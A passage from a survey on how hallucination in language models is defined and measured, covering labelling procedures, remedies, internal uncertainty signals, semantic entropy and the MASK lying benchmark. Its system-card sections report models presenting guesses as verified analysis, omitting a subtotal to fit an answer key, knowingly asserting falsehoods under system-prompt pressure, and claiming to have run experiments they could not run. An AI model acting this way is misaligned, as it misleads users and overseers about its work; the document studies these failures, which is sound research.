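| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The models seem to stop giving most of their invented answers once they have another option, while the share of errors despite knowledge stays the same. But the labelling rule ensures that this share can't fall. A question counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers it correctly even once, however much doubt it expresses elsewhere, so adding an instruction can never reduce the share.

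### Problems with the labels

Kim and colleagues start by defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect answer, but the formal rule for expressed uncertainty conflicts with this definition. Suppose a model knows nothing about Agnes Tolvery and answers "1874" without hesitation, as in answer 1, but says "I don't know" when the added instruction allows it. The rule moves this case from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, so it no longer counts as a hallucination, even though the user who asked the original question received a confident false answer. The fall from 0.36 to 0.04 therefore doesn't mean the models gave fewer such answers to the original prompts.

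Conversely, if a model replies "I don't know" to the original question but gives the right year to a reworded one, the question is classified as a semantic illusion and counts as a hallucination, even though the original reply contained no false statement. Testers could solve both problems by judging confidence from the original response alone and using the other conditions only to identify the type of error.

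Lucky guesses are a harder problem, because the label for errors despite knowledge uses the "any correct" rule. A single correct answer is enough for a model to count as knowing the fact, and the model gets many chances across hundreds of combinations of wording, instruction and setting. For the median question with this label, Gemma answered correctly in 17% of rewordings and Llama in 13%, or about five and four out of 30. Some of these correct answers may come from a weakly stored fact, and others from guessing among a few plausible names. Stable labels don't rule out guessing, because a model that guesses among the same names each time will also get stable labels.

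Simhi and colleagues counted an error as "despite knowledge" only if the model had answered the question correctly six times out of six, a much stricter rule than Kim and colleagues used. The choice of rule affects how common these errors look. For Gemma 2 on TriviaQA, they made up about 8% of all labelled errors with the truthful text and 27% with snowballing. In the study by Kim and colleagues, they made up 62%. The models and questions also differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the rules, since a question that the model answers correctly in four wordings out of 30 would usually count as unknown, or drop out, under Simhi and colleagues' rule.

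Luck could also explain part of the difference in how well the remedies work. If a model gives the right answer in about 15% of rewordings, a method that only made it answer again would correct roughly 15% of such errors. It would correct hardly any errors on questions that the model had failed under every condition. The uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5%, more than this 15% baseline, but comparing their result with zero exaggerates their effect.

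Kim and colleagues anticipate the charge that their result is circular, and they make several replies:

- The tested methods saw only the original prompt, and never the rewordings or the labels.
- The gap also appears for methods that do not reword questions, including some that act on the model's internal states.
- The gap holds for both models, with and without the "I don't know" instruction, and for every number of rewordings they tried.
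- The confabulation share is only an upper limit on what a model cannot access, because another rewording might still produce the right answer.

The first reply shows that no information leaked from the labels to the methods, but it doesn't remove the selection effect, because the labels still pick out questions the model sometimes answers correctly. The point about internal states is stronger and fits the steering results. It is less convincing for methods that change how the model picks its words, because the labelling conditions included such changes.

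The evidence best supports reading the labels as a measure of how close a model is to producing the right answer. That closeness predicts which errors a simple remedy can correct, but it is a matter of degree, so testers have to decide how close a model must be before they count it as knowing the answer.

### Do larger models make the same errors?

The experiments described so far used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which know much less than the leading ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The empty shelf in the title stands for a fact the model has not stored, and the lost key for one it has stored but cannot retrieve.

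To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either task were correct. They then asked four questions without the text, two in the order in which Wikipedia presents the fact and two in reverse. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if most of its responses to each of the four questions were correct.

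The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 26% to 34%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Larger models thus make fewer errors from ignorance, at least about facts on Wikipedia, and a larger share of their errors occurs despite knowledge.

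Obscure facts followed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. A wrong answer about a minor chemist may therefore be an error despite knowledge, even if ignorance seems the natural explanation.

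Labels based only on rewording a question probably overstate ignorance, since a model might fail all 30 rewordings and still produce the fact in another context. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. A new wording may still help with one question and hurt with another, since such effects would cancel out in the comparison. But reversing the question had a clear effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse.

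Calderon and colleagues tried a different remedy by letting the models reason before answering. In models built to reason, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but did not know, and 5% to 20% of those it had not stored. This is the best evidence that the two kinds of error differ, because the test for whether a model had stored a fact did not involve reasoning. The stored facts may simply have been easier, and reasoning may help a model work out easy answers. The researchers consider this less likely because each question concerned a single fact that needed no chain of deductions.

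Newer models are still inconsistent on tasks they can do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every try and every related version. Under an "any correct" rule, nearly all of these models' failures would count as failures despite ability.

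This supports the split only indirectly, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. One task, for instance, is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Miscounting them isn't a failure to recall a fact. Kelly and colleagues built the test from prompts that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They also found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, so the remedy that works for forgotten facts may not work for other kinds of inconsistency.

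### What different remedies justify

Studies of four quite different remedies have found the same result, although they use different criteria to separate the two kinds of error.

| Remedy | Source | Errors despite knowledge corrected | Errors from ignorance corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective sentence in the prompt | Simhi and colleagues | 9–51% | 1–3% |
| Steering | Simhi and colleagues | 13–21% | 5–7% |
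| Uncertainty-based methods | Kim and colleagues | 29.5% of those flagged | 3.9% of those flagged |
| Reasoning before answering | Calderon and colleagues | 40–65% of stored facts | 5–20% of facts not stored |

This is a good reason to report the two kinds of error separately. A developer who knows that most of a model's errors occur despite knowledge can try changing the prompt or allowing more reasoning before paying for new training data. In an audit by Kim and colleagues, 15% of the papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and most of these had not checked whether rewording the question would have been enough. The wrong remedy can also do harm. For example, teaching a model to abstain from every question it sometimes gets wrong would suppress answers it could have given correctly.

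The fact that the two kinds of error need different remedies doesn't show that only one of them is hallucination. Bacterial and viral pneumonia need different drugs, but doctors call both pneumonia. That conclusion would require assuming that a term should cover only errors with the same remedy, which would also split each kind of error. Among errors from ignorance, a model that has never seen Tolvery's birth year needs the information, while one that learned a false year from a faulty reference work needs correction. Errors despite knowledge would be split because reasoning recovers some stored facts but not others.

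The remedies also overlap, since outside information corrects errors of both kinds. A company that connects its model to a reliable search engine may therefore have little need to tell them apart. The best remedy can also change as methods improve, so a definition based on remedies would be awkward, because a better prompt could mean that the same wrong answer no longer counted as a hallucination.

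Simhi and colleagues use "hallucination" for factually incorrect outputs and describe ignorance and error despite knowledge as two types of it. Kim and colleagues also use the word for both types. Neither group argues for restricting it, so anyone who wants to reserve it for one type needs a different argument, for example that a model makes something up only when it lacks the fact.

### How the two procedures label the six answers

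The table shows how each procedure would probably treat the six sample answers about Tolvery, who was born in 1868.

| Answer | Simhi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No information, makes up "1874" | Error from ignorance | Confabulation, or expressed uncertainty if any condition draws doubt |
| 2. Gives 1868 to other wordings, now "1874" | Error despite knowledge, if all six neutral tries give 1868 | Semantic illusion |
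| 3. No information, makes up "1868" | Left out, or correct if the model repeats its guess | Not a hallucination |
| 4. Repeats "1874" from a faulty reference work | Error from ignorance | Confabulation |
| 5. "Perhaps 1874, but I am guessing" | No separate category | Expressed uncertainty, unless some condition gives 1868 |
| 6. Told to give wrong dates, answers "1874" | Error despite knowledge | Depends on whether the instruction stays in place |

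Answers 1 and 2, which looked identical from the text alone, now get different labels, though both are still hallucinations. The label for answer 1 is less reliable, because a lucky guess on one of the rewordings would change it to "semantic illusion".

Answers 1 and 4 get the same label in both procedures, which can happen whenever testers only count correct answers. Testers could partly distinguish these errors by checking whether the wrong answers vary. When asked repeatedly, a model that makes up a year may give a different one each time, while the model in answer 4 would probably repeat "1874" even if allowed to say "I don't know".

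A correct answer under other conditions does not explain why a model gave a wrong one. In Answer 6, the model gave a wrong year because someone told it to give wrong dates, and neither "ignorance" nor "error despite knowledge" captures that cause. If testers remove the instruction, the model answers "1868" and seems to have erred despite knowing the answer. If they keep the instruction and only reword the question, the model gives a wrong year every time and seems not to know the answer.

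## Does it matter whether the model could tell that it was unsure?

Rephrasing a question can show that a model is able to produce the right answer, but not whether it was guessing when it gave the wrong one. Another standard addresses this by counting an answer as a hallucination if the model gives it firmly despite signs, in its reasoning or internal workings, that it doesn't have the answer. Under this standard, the fault is hiding the doubt, so it doesn't matter whether the model has stored the fact somewhere, or even whether the answer is correct.

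Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July report on the model's abilities and risks, describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

Anthropic uses the word "hallucinations" for wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test covering 41 topics, but not for these cases of hidden doubt. Compared with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy and a 6% higher rate of hallucinations on this test, so it must have abstained less often. The test and the finding about hidden doubt concern different faults, because a model can answer wrongly without any sign of doubt and can also doubt an answer that turns out to be right.

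### How Anthropic established that the model was unsure

Opus 5 can write out its reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking text, before it replies. Anthropic looked for cases where the model expressed doubt in this text but not in its final answer. It used Opus 4.8 to summarize about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training, in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Various Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims.

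The clearest worrying pattern, mostly in mathematics, was a final answer more confident than the thinking text could support. In one example, the model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its thinking text, it guessed that the usual answer to such puzzles is B and ended with "Hmm, without clearer net, I'll go with B." It then told the user that only one option keeps the diagonals consistent where the faces meet, as though it had checked.

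More rarely, the model gave a different answer from the one it had reached. When asked to score how likely a program was to compile, it settled on 0.85 several times in its thinking text, then answered 0.82 without explanation. This is a weaker example of hidden doubt because the model had reached a conclusion.

Anthropic gives no rate for either pattern, and a surprising number of cases could still be a tiny share of 1.5 million episodes. The closest figure comes from monitoring the model's use inside the company, where it gave a seriously misleading account of the calculation behind its answer in less than 0.01% of monitored responses. In one such case, the model calculated 3,300, which was not among the options. It guessed which option the answer key contained and left out a subtotal that would have exposed the mismatch. The monitoring figure doesn't cover ordinary confident guesses, so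 it can't replace the missing rate.

Other results in the system card are mixed. People who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that it made overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data, and often retracted them theatrically. Yet it got close to the top score on a test that Anthropic labels "overconfidence", better than any earlier Claude model. That test checks whether a model reads the documentation before it runs an unfamiliar command, so a high score doesn't rule out presenting a guess as an analysis.

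Thinking text is unusually direct evidence of a model's doubt, but a model may leave its doubt unwritten, or write "hmm" out of habit. The examples also come from training, where a confident guess at a multiple-choice question can earn a reward, so the pattern may be more or less common in ordinary use.

Anthropic also used Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, which turns internal activity into text, on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged. When the model invented facts, the tool's descriptions repeatedly labelled the content as a fabrication. If this result holds up, the model's internal activity carries a sign of fabrication even when its visible text doesn't. But the transcripts were a selected group, mostly from an early version of the model.

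### Signs that a name is familiar

Researchers have found more specific signs inside models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden state into "features" that each tend to respond to one recognizable kind of content. They asked small Gemma and Llama models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

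Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features showed this pattern across all four kinds of names, which suggests that they track familiarity in general.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest Gemma model, it declined almost every question. When they removed the feature's influence from the weights, it declined far fewer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

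The sign does not always show in what the model says. When asked whether they were sure they knew a certain player or film, the models leaned towards "yes" even for names they did not know. The standard is about this gap between the sign and the model's answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that helped predict wrong answers before the model gave them. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation". Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the feature would rank the wrong one as more doubtful about 73% of the time (an AUROC of 0.732), compared with 50% for guessing.

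Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model therefore names a sport for Michael Jordan but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

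The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When they suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model probably recognized Karpathy's name and treated that as a sign that it could answer.

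This case is awkward for a standard based on the model's own signs of uncertainty. The model clearly fabricated the authorship, but the relevant sign indicated that it could answer. One could reply that the sign was weak and the model should have hesitated. Whether the answer was a hallucination then depends on how weak a sign must be before it counts as doubt.

Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about how much they have explained. They had to change features very strongly to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

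### Measuring doubt from repeated answers

People without access to a model's internals can look for doubt by asking the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the answers differ in meaning. They sample ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*),

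where *P*(*c*) is the probability of the group of answers *c*, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each logically implies the other, given the question. "1874" and "She was born in 1874" therefore count as one answer. In the simplest version, *P*(*c*) is just the share of the samples in the group.

Suppose that a tester asks three models ten times each for Agnes Tolvery's birth year.

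| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "1874" four times, "1871" three times, "1868" twice, "1880" once | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 1.28 |
| "1874" nine times, "1868" once | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| "1874" ten times | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |

The first model seems to be guessing among plausible years. The third shows no doubt but is wrong every time. It may have learned a false date, or have no information and always make the same guess.

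Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, that is, dependent on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In their example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right variant and sometimes a wrong one, given identical instructions. They exclude consistent errors learned from faulty training data, "lies" told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They consider it unhelpful to call all of these hallucinations.

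Their use of the word conflicts with that of Kim and colleagues, who call an error a confabulation only if the model never answers correctly under any condition. Since the model in the sotorasib example sometimes answers correctly, Kim and colleagues' procedure would probably classify its wrong answers as semantic illusions. Two studies can therefore report opposite findings about "confabulations" even when their evidence about how models behave is consistent.

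Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 to 0.698 for three other methods. The test covered all wrong answers, including the consistent ones that the method can't detect, so the score probably understates how well semantic entropy detects the arbitrary ones. The method can also treat differences in detail as uncertainty. When a model gave a launch date sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

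A model's answers can vary even when it is well informed. Asked to name any chemist born in the nineteenth century, for example, it can give ten different correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate this variation from variation caused by missing information. The problem does not arise for a birth year, which has only one correct value.

It is less clear whether semantic entropy shows that the model could tell it was unsure. The spread can be seen only by collecting many answers and comparing them, and the user sees just one. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognizing the limits of their knowledge than earlier work suggested, but add that "they just don't know they know what they don't know". A strict version of the standard would require a sign present while the model produces the answer, such as the unknown-name features or the thinking text, while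 a looser version would accept any sign an outside tester can extract.

### Errors that the model shows no doubt about

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that many wrong answers come without signs of doubt, so the standard and the false-statement definition classify many answers differently. The researchers studied errors that models made despite knowing the correct answer, to rule out cases where the model had simply learned a false one.

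They selected known questions by the six-out-of-six rule of their earlier study, then put each one after either the Alice-Bob text from that study or a child's request for help with a school project. When the model now gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first word or word-piece of the answer,
- the gap between that probability and the probability of the next most likely word or word-piece,
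- semantic entropy.

The threshold between certain and uncertain answers was the one that best separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest made its errors with at least as much certainty as a smaller model from the same family.

These certain errors recurred across the two texts more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, 27% of the certain errors that occurred with either text occurred with both. Random groups of errors of the same size would have overlapped by less than 4%.

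However, the threshold for calling a model "certain" can be low. For one Mistral model it was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the model's errors exceeded it. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.55 is hardly sure. The evidence is stronger for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which gave about 20% of its wrong answers a probability of 0.9 or more.

A high probability also measures how sure the model is of what to write next, which is not always how sure it is of the fact. The Alice-Bob text asks the model to play a weak student, so a confident wrong answer may be a confident imitation of Bob. This objection doesn't apply to the later study *HACK*, in which Simhi and colleagues used ordinary requests and still found that 9% to 43% of errors despite knowledge were certain. They arrange hallucinations in a grid, with certainty measured inside the model and not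 by its wording:

| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the correct answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Lacks the correct answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The grid shows that whether a model knows the answer is separate from whether it is certain. A standard based on hidden doubt covers the right-hand column, and one based on ignorance covers the bottom row, so only one cell falls under both.

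Errors that a model makes with high certainty are also a practical problem, because one popular remedy is to make the model abstain when its certainty is low. Simhi and colleagues tested three versions of this remedy in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and each failed to prevent a substantial share of these errors. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but it would also suppress correct answers given with little certainty.

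A model can look certain from its output probabilities even when its internal computation shows a competing answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) traces eight confident errors through models' computation, including one about the country where the Battle of Waterloo took place. In each case, the model gave the false answer a probability of at least 0.97, while the late stages of its computation suppressed the correct one. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

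### Do the signs track errors in general?

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, including semantic entropy and methods that use word probabilities, attention patterns or the model's assessment of its own answer. They tested these methods with three small open models, on the three HalluLens tests and on answers that people had checked against a supplied document. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and no method was reliable in all 12 combinations of model and task.

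Most methods separated right from wrong answers moderately well or better on the short closed-book questions of PreciseWikiQA, but they did much worse on answers based on a document. For Llama 2 13B, answer length was the best predictor of hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.75, ahead of the best uncertainty method at 0.69. A longer answer has more room for an unsupported statement, and the model hallucinated in 27% of its shortest answers and 85% of its longest.

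A method for measuring a model's uncertainty that worked well on one task was not especially likely to work well on another. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the task, the agreement between the rankings of the methods was only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A tester who relies on "the model's uncertainty" therefore has to specify the method and the task.

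The study is a good reason to distrust any general hallucination detector based on uncertainty. It is weaker evidence against the standard itself for questions like the one about Tolvery, where the methods worked best. The models it tested are much older and smaller than the leading ones, though uncertainty-based methods also missed many errors in the newer small models that Kim and colleagues tested.

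Evidence on recent models mostly concerns the confidence they report when asked. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 usually reported lower confidence in hallucinated answers than in correct ones. Their confidence in hallucinated answers was still often high, so it did not reliably distinguish the two. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a study of frontier models, divides failures into hallucinations, knowledge gaps and reasoning failures. Confidence was highest for hallucinations, at 0.837 before reasoning and 0.758 after it. With knowledge gaps, the models often began unsure and became less confident after answering. Counting knowledge gaps as hallucinations would therefore lower the confidence measured for hallucinations.

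*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that the open models OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral stated higher confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. The AUROC was 0.28 to 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The confidence scores are still informative, because a tester could reverse them and treat high confidence as a warning. But that would work only if the same pattern held for other models and questions, and the results for the newer models suggest that it doesn't.

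None of this shows that recent models lack internal signs of doubt. In the cube puzzle, Opus 5 expressed doubt in its thinking text but not in its reply, so a tester who saw only the reply would have concluded that the model was sure. Stated confidence is the easiest sign of a model's certainty to collect, but it is probably the least reliable.

### What the standard captures and what it misses

The standard identifies a fault that a model could avoid without learning anything new. Opus 5 could have told the user that it was guessing without having a clearer picture of the cube. The fault is the same whether or not B was the right option, so the standard also covers statements that are true by luck, which the false-statement definition misses. Telling users that an answer is a guess gives them more reason to check it than an invented analysis does.

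A model that is sure and wrong does not fabricate under this standard. This fits the ordinary use of "fabricate", since we don't usually accuse people of making something up when they sincerely misremember it. It fits "hallucinate" less well, because most people who use that word want it to include confident false answers, which are the hardest for a user to catch. The standard would exclude the errors that Simhi and colleagues found models making with certainty, even though the models could give the right answer.

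Defining hallucination by hidden doubt also makes overconfident models look better. If training raises a model's certainty without improving its answers, fewer of its errors come with signs of doubt, and its hallucination rate falls. This is a realistic worry, because Simhi and colleagues found that models trained further to follow instructions were more certain of their errors than the original versions. A developer could even lower the rate by training the model not to write down its doubts. For these reasons, it is better to report hidden doubt separately, alongside the number of wrong answers, than to use it to define hallucination.

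The table compares the standard with the narrower definition of confabulation by Farquhar and colleagues. Tolvery was born in 1868.

| Answer | Firm answer despite signs of doubt? | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No information, makes up "1874" | Probably, unless the model was sure of its guess | Yes, if repeated answers vary |
| 2. Gives 1868 to other wordings, now "1874" | Only if there were signs of doubt about "1874" | Yes, if repeated answers to this wording vary |
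| 3. No information, makes up "1868" | Same as answer 1 | No, because it is correct |
| 4. Repeats "1874" from a faulty reference work | No, if the model is sure of it | No, because the model is consistently wrong |
| 5. "Perhaps 1874, but I am guessing" | No, because it expresses the doubt | Unclear |
| 6. Told to give wrong dates, answers "1874" | No | No, because the instruction explains the answer |

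The standard classifies answers 1 and 3 alike, which fits the fact that the model made up both years in the same way. It also classifies answers 1 and 4 differently, although the two procedures that count correct answers gave them the same label. However, the descriptions of answers 1, 2 and 3 are no longer enough to classify them. Someone has to measure the model's doubt, and different measures may give different results.

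Answer 6 shows how semantic entropy can mislead as a measure of uncertainty. A model that follows the instruction might give a different wrong year each time, so its semantic entropy would be high even though it has the right year. If the model is at fault, it is for stating a date it has reason to reject, which raises the question of lying.

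## When is a false answer a lie, and when is it only made up?

A person who gives a false answer may know the right one, may believe that their answer is false, or may not care whether it is true. Each of these conditions can occur without the others, though people often confuse them. A student who has never heard of Agnes Tolvery can be fairly sure that a birth year picked at random is wrong. A historian who knows her birth year can misstate it without noticing.

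Lying depends on what the speaker believes about the statement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a traditional definition from philosophy, on which a liar makes a statement that they know or believe to be false and intends the listener to accept it as true. Under this definition, a liar doesn't need to know the correct answer, and someone who says something true has still lied if they believed it was false and hoped to mislead.

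The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

Whether a claim is fabricated depends on where it came from. United States rules on research misconduct define fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. A chemist who invents a boiling point and reports it has fabricated it, whether or not they know the real one.

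### The invented birthdays

A speaker can disbelieve an answer without knowing the right one, as the birthday test by Kalai and colleagues shows. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in that test. A person with no information who picked a date at random would have a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so they could be 99.7% sure that their answer was wrong. If they also wanted the listener to believe it, they would come very close to lying. Whether they lied would depend on whether being almost certain that a statement is false amounts to believing it false. Philosophers disagree about this in the case of lottery tickets, since a buyer can be almost certain that a ticket will lose without quite believing that it will.

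Whether a made-up answer looks like a lie also depends on the number of possible answers. Someone who picks one of fifty equally plausible birth years for Tolvery has a 98% chance of being wrong, so the answer looks like a lie because the speaker has good reason to think it false. A guess about whether she was born in the first or second half of the year is only made up, because it is right about half the time and the speaker has no reason to think it false.

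In the birthday test, the model was told to give a date only if it knew the answer, so giving any date also implies that it knows. A model that is guessing can tell that this implied claim is false without knowing the birthday, and the claim would be false even if the guess were right.

A model may differ from a human guesser, however. DeepSeek-V3's three dates are good evidence of fabrication, because they suggest that it had no settled answer. They are much weaker evidence of lying, since they don't show that it represented each date as improbable or aimed to mislead anyone.

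### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

Ren and colleagues built MASK to test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. They leave open whether models believe things in the human sense, and define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. The test has 1,500 examples about checkable facts, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Each example goes through three steps:

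1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. Testers ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which value each reply commits to, and a program compares the values.

Let *S* be what the model states under pressure, *B* what it believes, and *T* the truth. The model lies if *S* ≠ *B*, and it is inaccurate if *B* ≠ *T*. The table applies these definitions to the example of Tolvery, who was born in 1868.

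| Says under pressure | Says in neutral prompts | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 1874 | Honest | Inaccurate |
| 1874 | 1868 | Lie | Accurate |
| 1868 | 1874 | Lie | Inaccurate |
| 1874 | A different year each time | No belief, so not a lie | No belief |

MASK therefore labels an honest mistake and a lie differently, even when the model writes the same year in both cases. But it has no label for a made-up answer. It would class DeepSeek-V3's birthdays as "no belief", because the model never settled on a date. A speaker can disbelieve a particular date without believing another, and MASK doesn't test for this.

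Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. In their published ranking of ten, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or shown no consistent belief in at least 27%. The main honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so a model can raise its score by evading questions instead of lying.

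Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). If lies were just another kind of factual error, honesty should have improved along with accuracy. Part of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring, though, because an answer can count as a lie on this test only if the model has a consistent belief, and larger models probably have more consistent beliefs.

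The test also doesn't check for intent. Ren and colleagues instead chose situations in which a false reply could plausibly mislead someone. When a user asks for a false press statement, the user knows it is false, but its readers might be misled. A human ghostwriter in that position would be helping someone else lie, but MASK counts the statement as the model's own lie, which goes further than the traditional definition clearly supports.

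### Falsehoods that a model judges harmless

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On MASK, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The drop came from cases in which the system prompt, the instructions given before the conversation, steered the model towards claims it had rejected when asked neutrally. It wrote, for example, that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it recognized that the claims were false but went along with them, partly because it judged the requests "low-harm".

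This is unusually good evidence that a model disbelieved its own statement, because the disbelief shows in both its reasoning and its neutral answers. Ignorance can't explain the error, so teaching the model more about the moon landing wouldn't prevent it. Whether the statement is a lie still depends on the audience. A company misleads nobody by having the model play a conspiracy theorist who is obviously a comic character, but a user who can't see the system prompt may take the same words seriously.

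Other measures of the same model moved in different directions. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files and users' messages less than earlier models, and less often claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't. On AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. A model can therefore become more likely to state known falsehoods while inventing less about material in its context.

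The system card also describes a fabrication much like those in research misconduct cases. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies. It then reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it could not run code in that session. Anthropic's tool for turning the model's internal activity into text described the passage as an invented account of an experiment.

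The second strategy may be better, but the model couldn't have known that from a test, and its claim to have run one is false either way. If the tool's description is right, the model also had the information it needed to reject that claim. So a speaker who doesn't know the right answer can still make a knowingly false statement about how they reached the one they gave.

### Is every untrue answer a hallucination?

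Some researchers who study lying treat hallucination as whatever is left over. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, describe hallucinations as unintentional falsehoods and lying as knowingly generating falsehoods for a further purpose. Their formulas are broader than these descriptions:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

P(truth) is the total probability that the model gives a correct answer, and "lying intent" means that the prompt tells or encourages it to lie.

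Neither formula includes what the model believes. Suppose a model knows nothing about Tolvery and happens to answer 1868 2% of the time, whether or not the prompt tells it to lie. Both probabilities are then 0.98, and the model appears to be very good at lying about a fact it doesn't know. Taken literally, the first formula also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, since it isn't a correct answer. Huan and colleagues justify the formula by saying that ordinary models usually answer simple questions directly.

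Their experiments are more careful than the formulas. In one, they chose questions that a small Llama model got wrong less than 10% of the time normally but more than 90% of the time when told to lie. They then switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. With those heads off, the model told to lie gave false answers at roughly the normal rate. Because the model usually had the right answers to these questions, this is good evidence that false answers given on instruction rely on parts of the model that ordinary errors don't.

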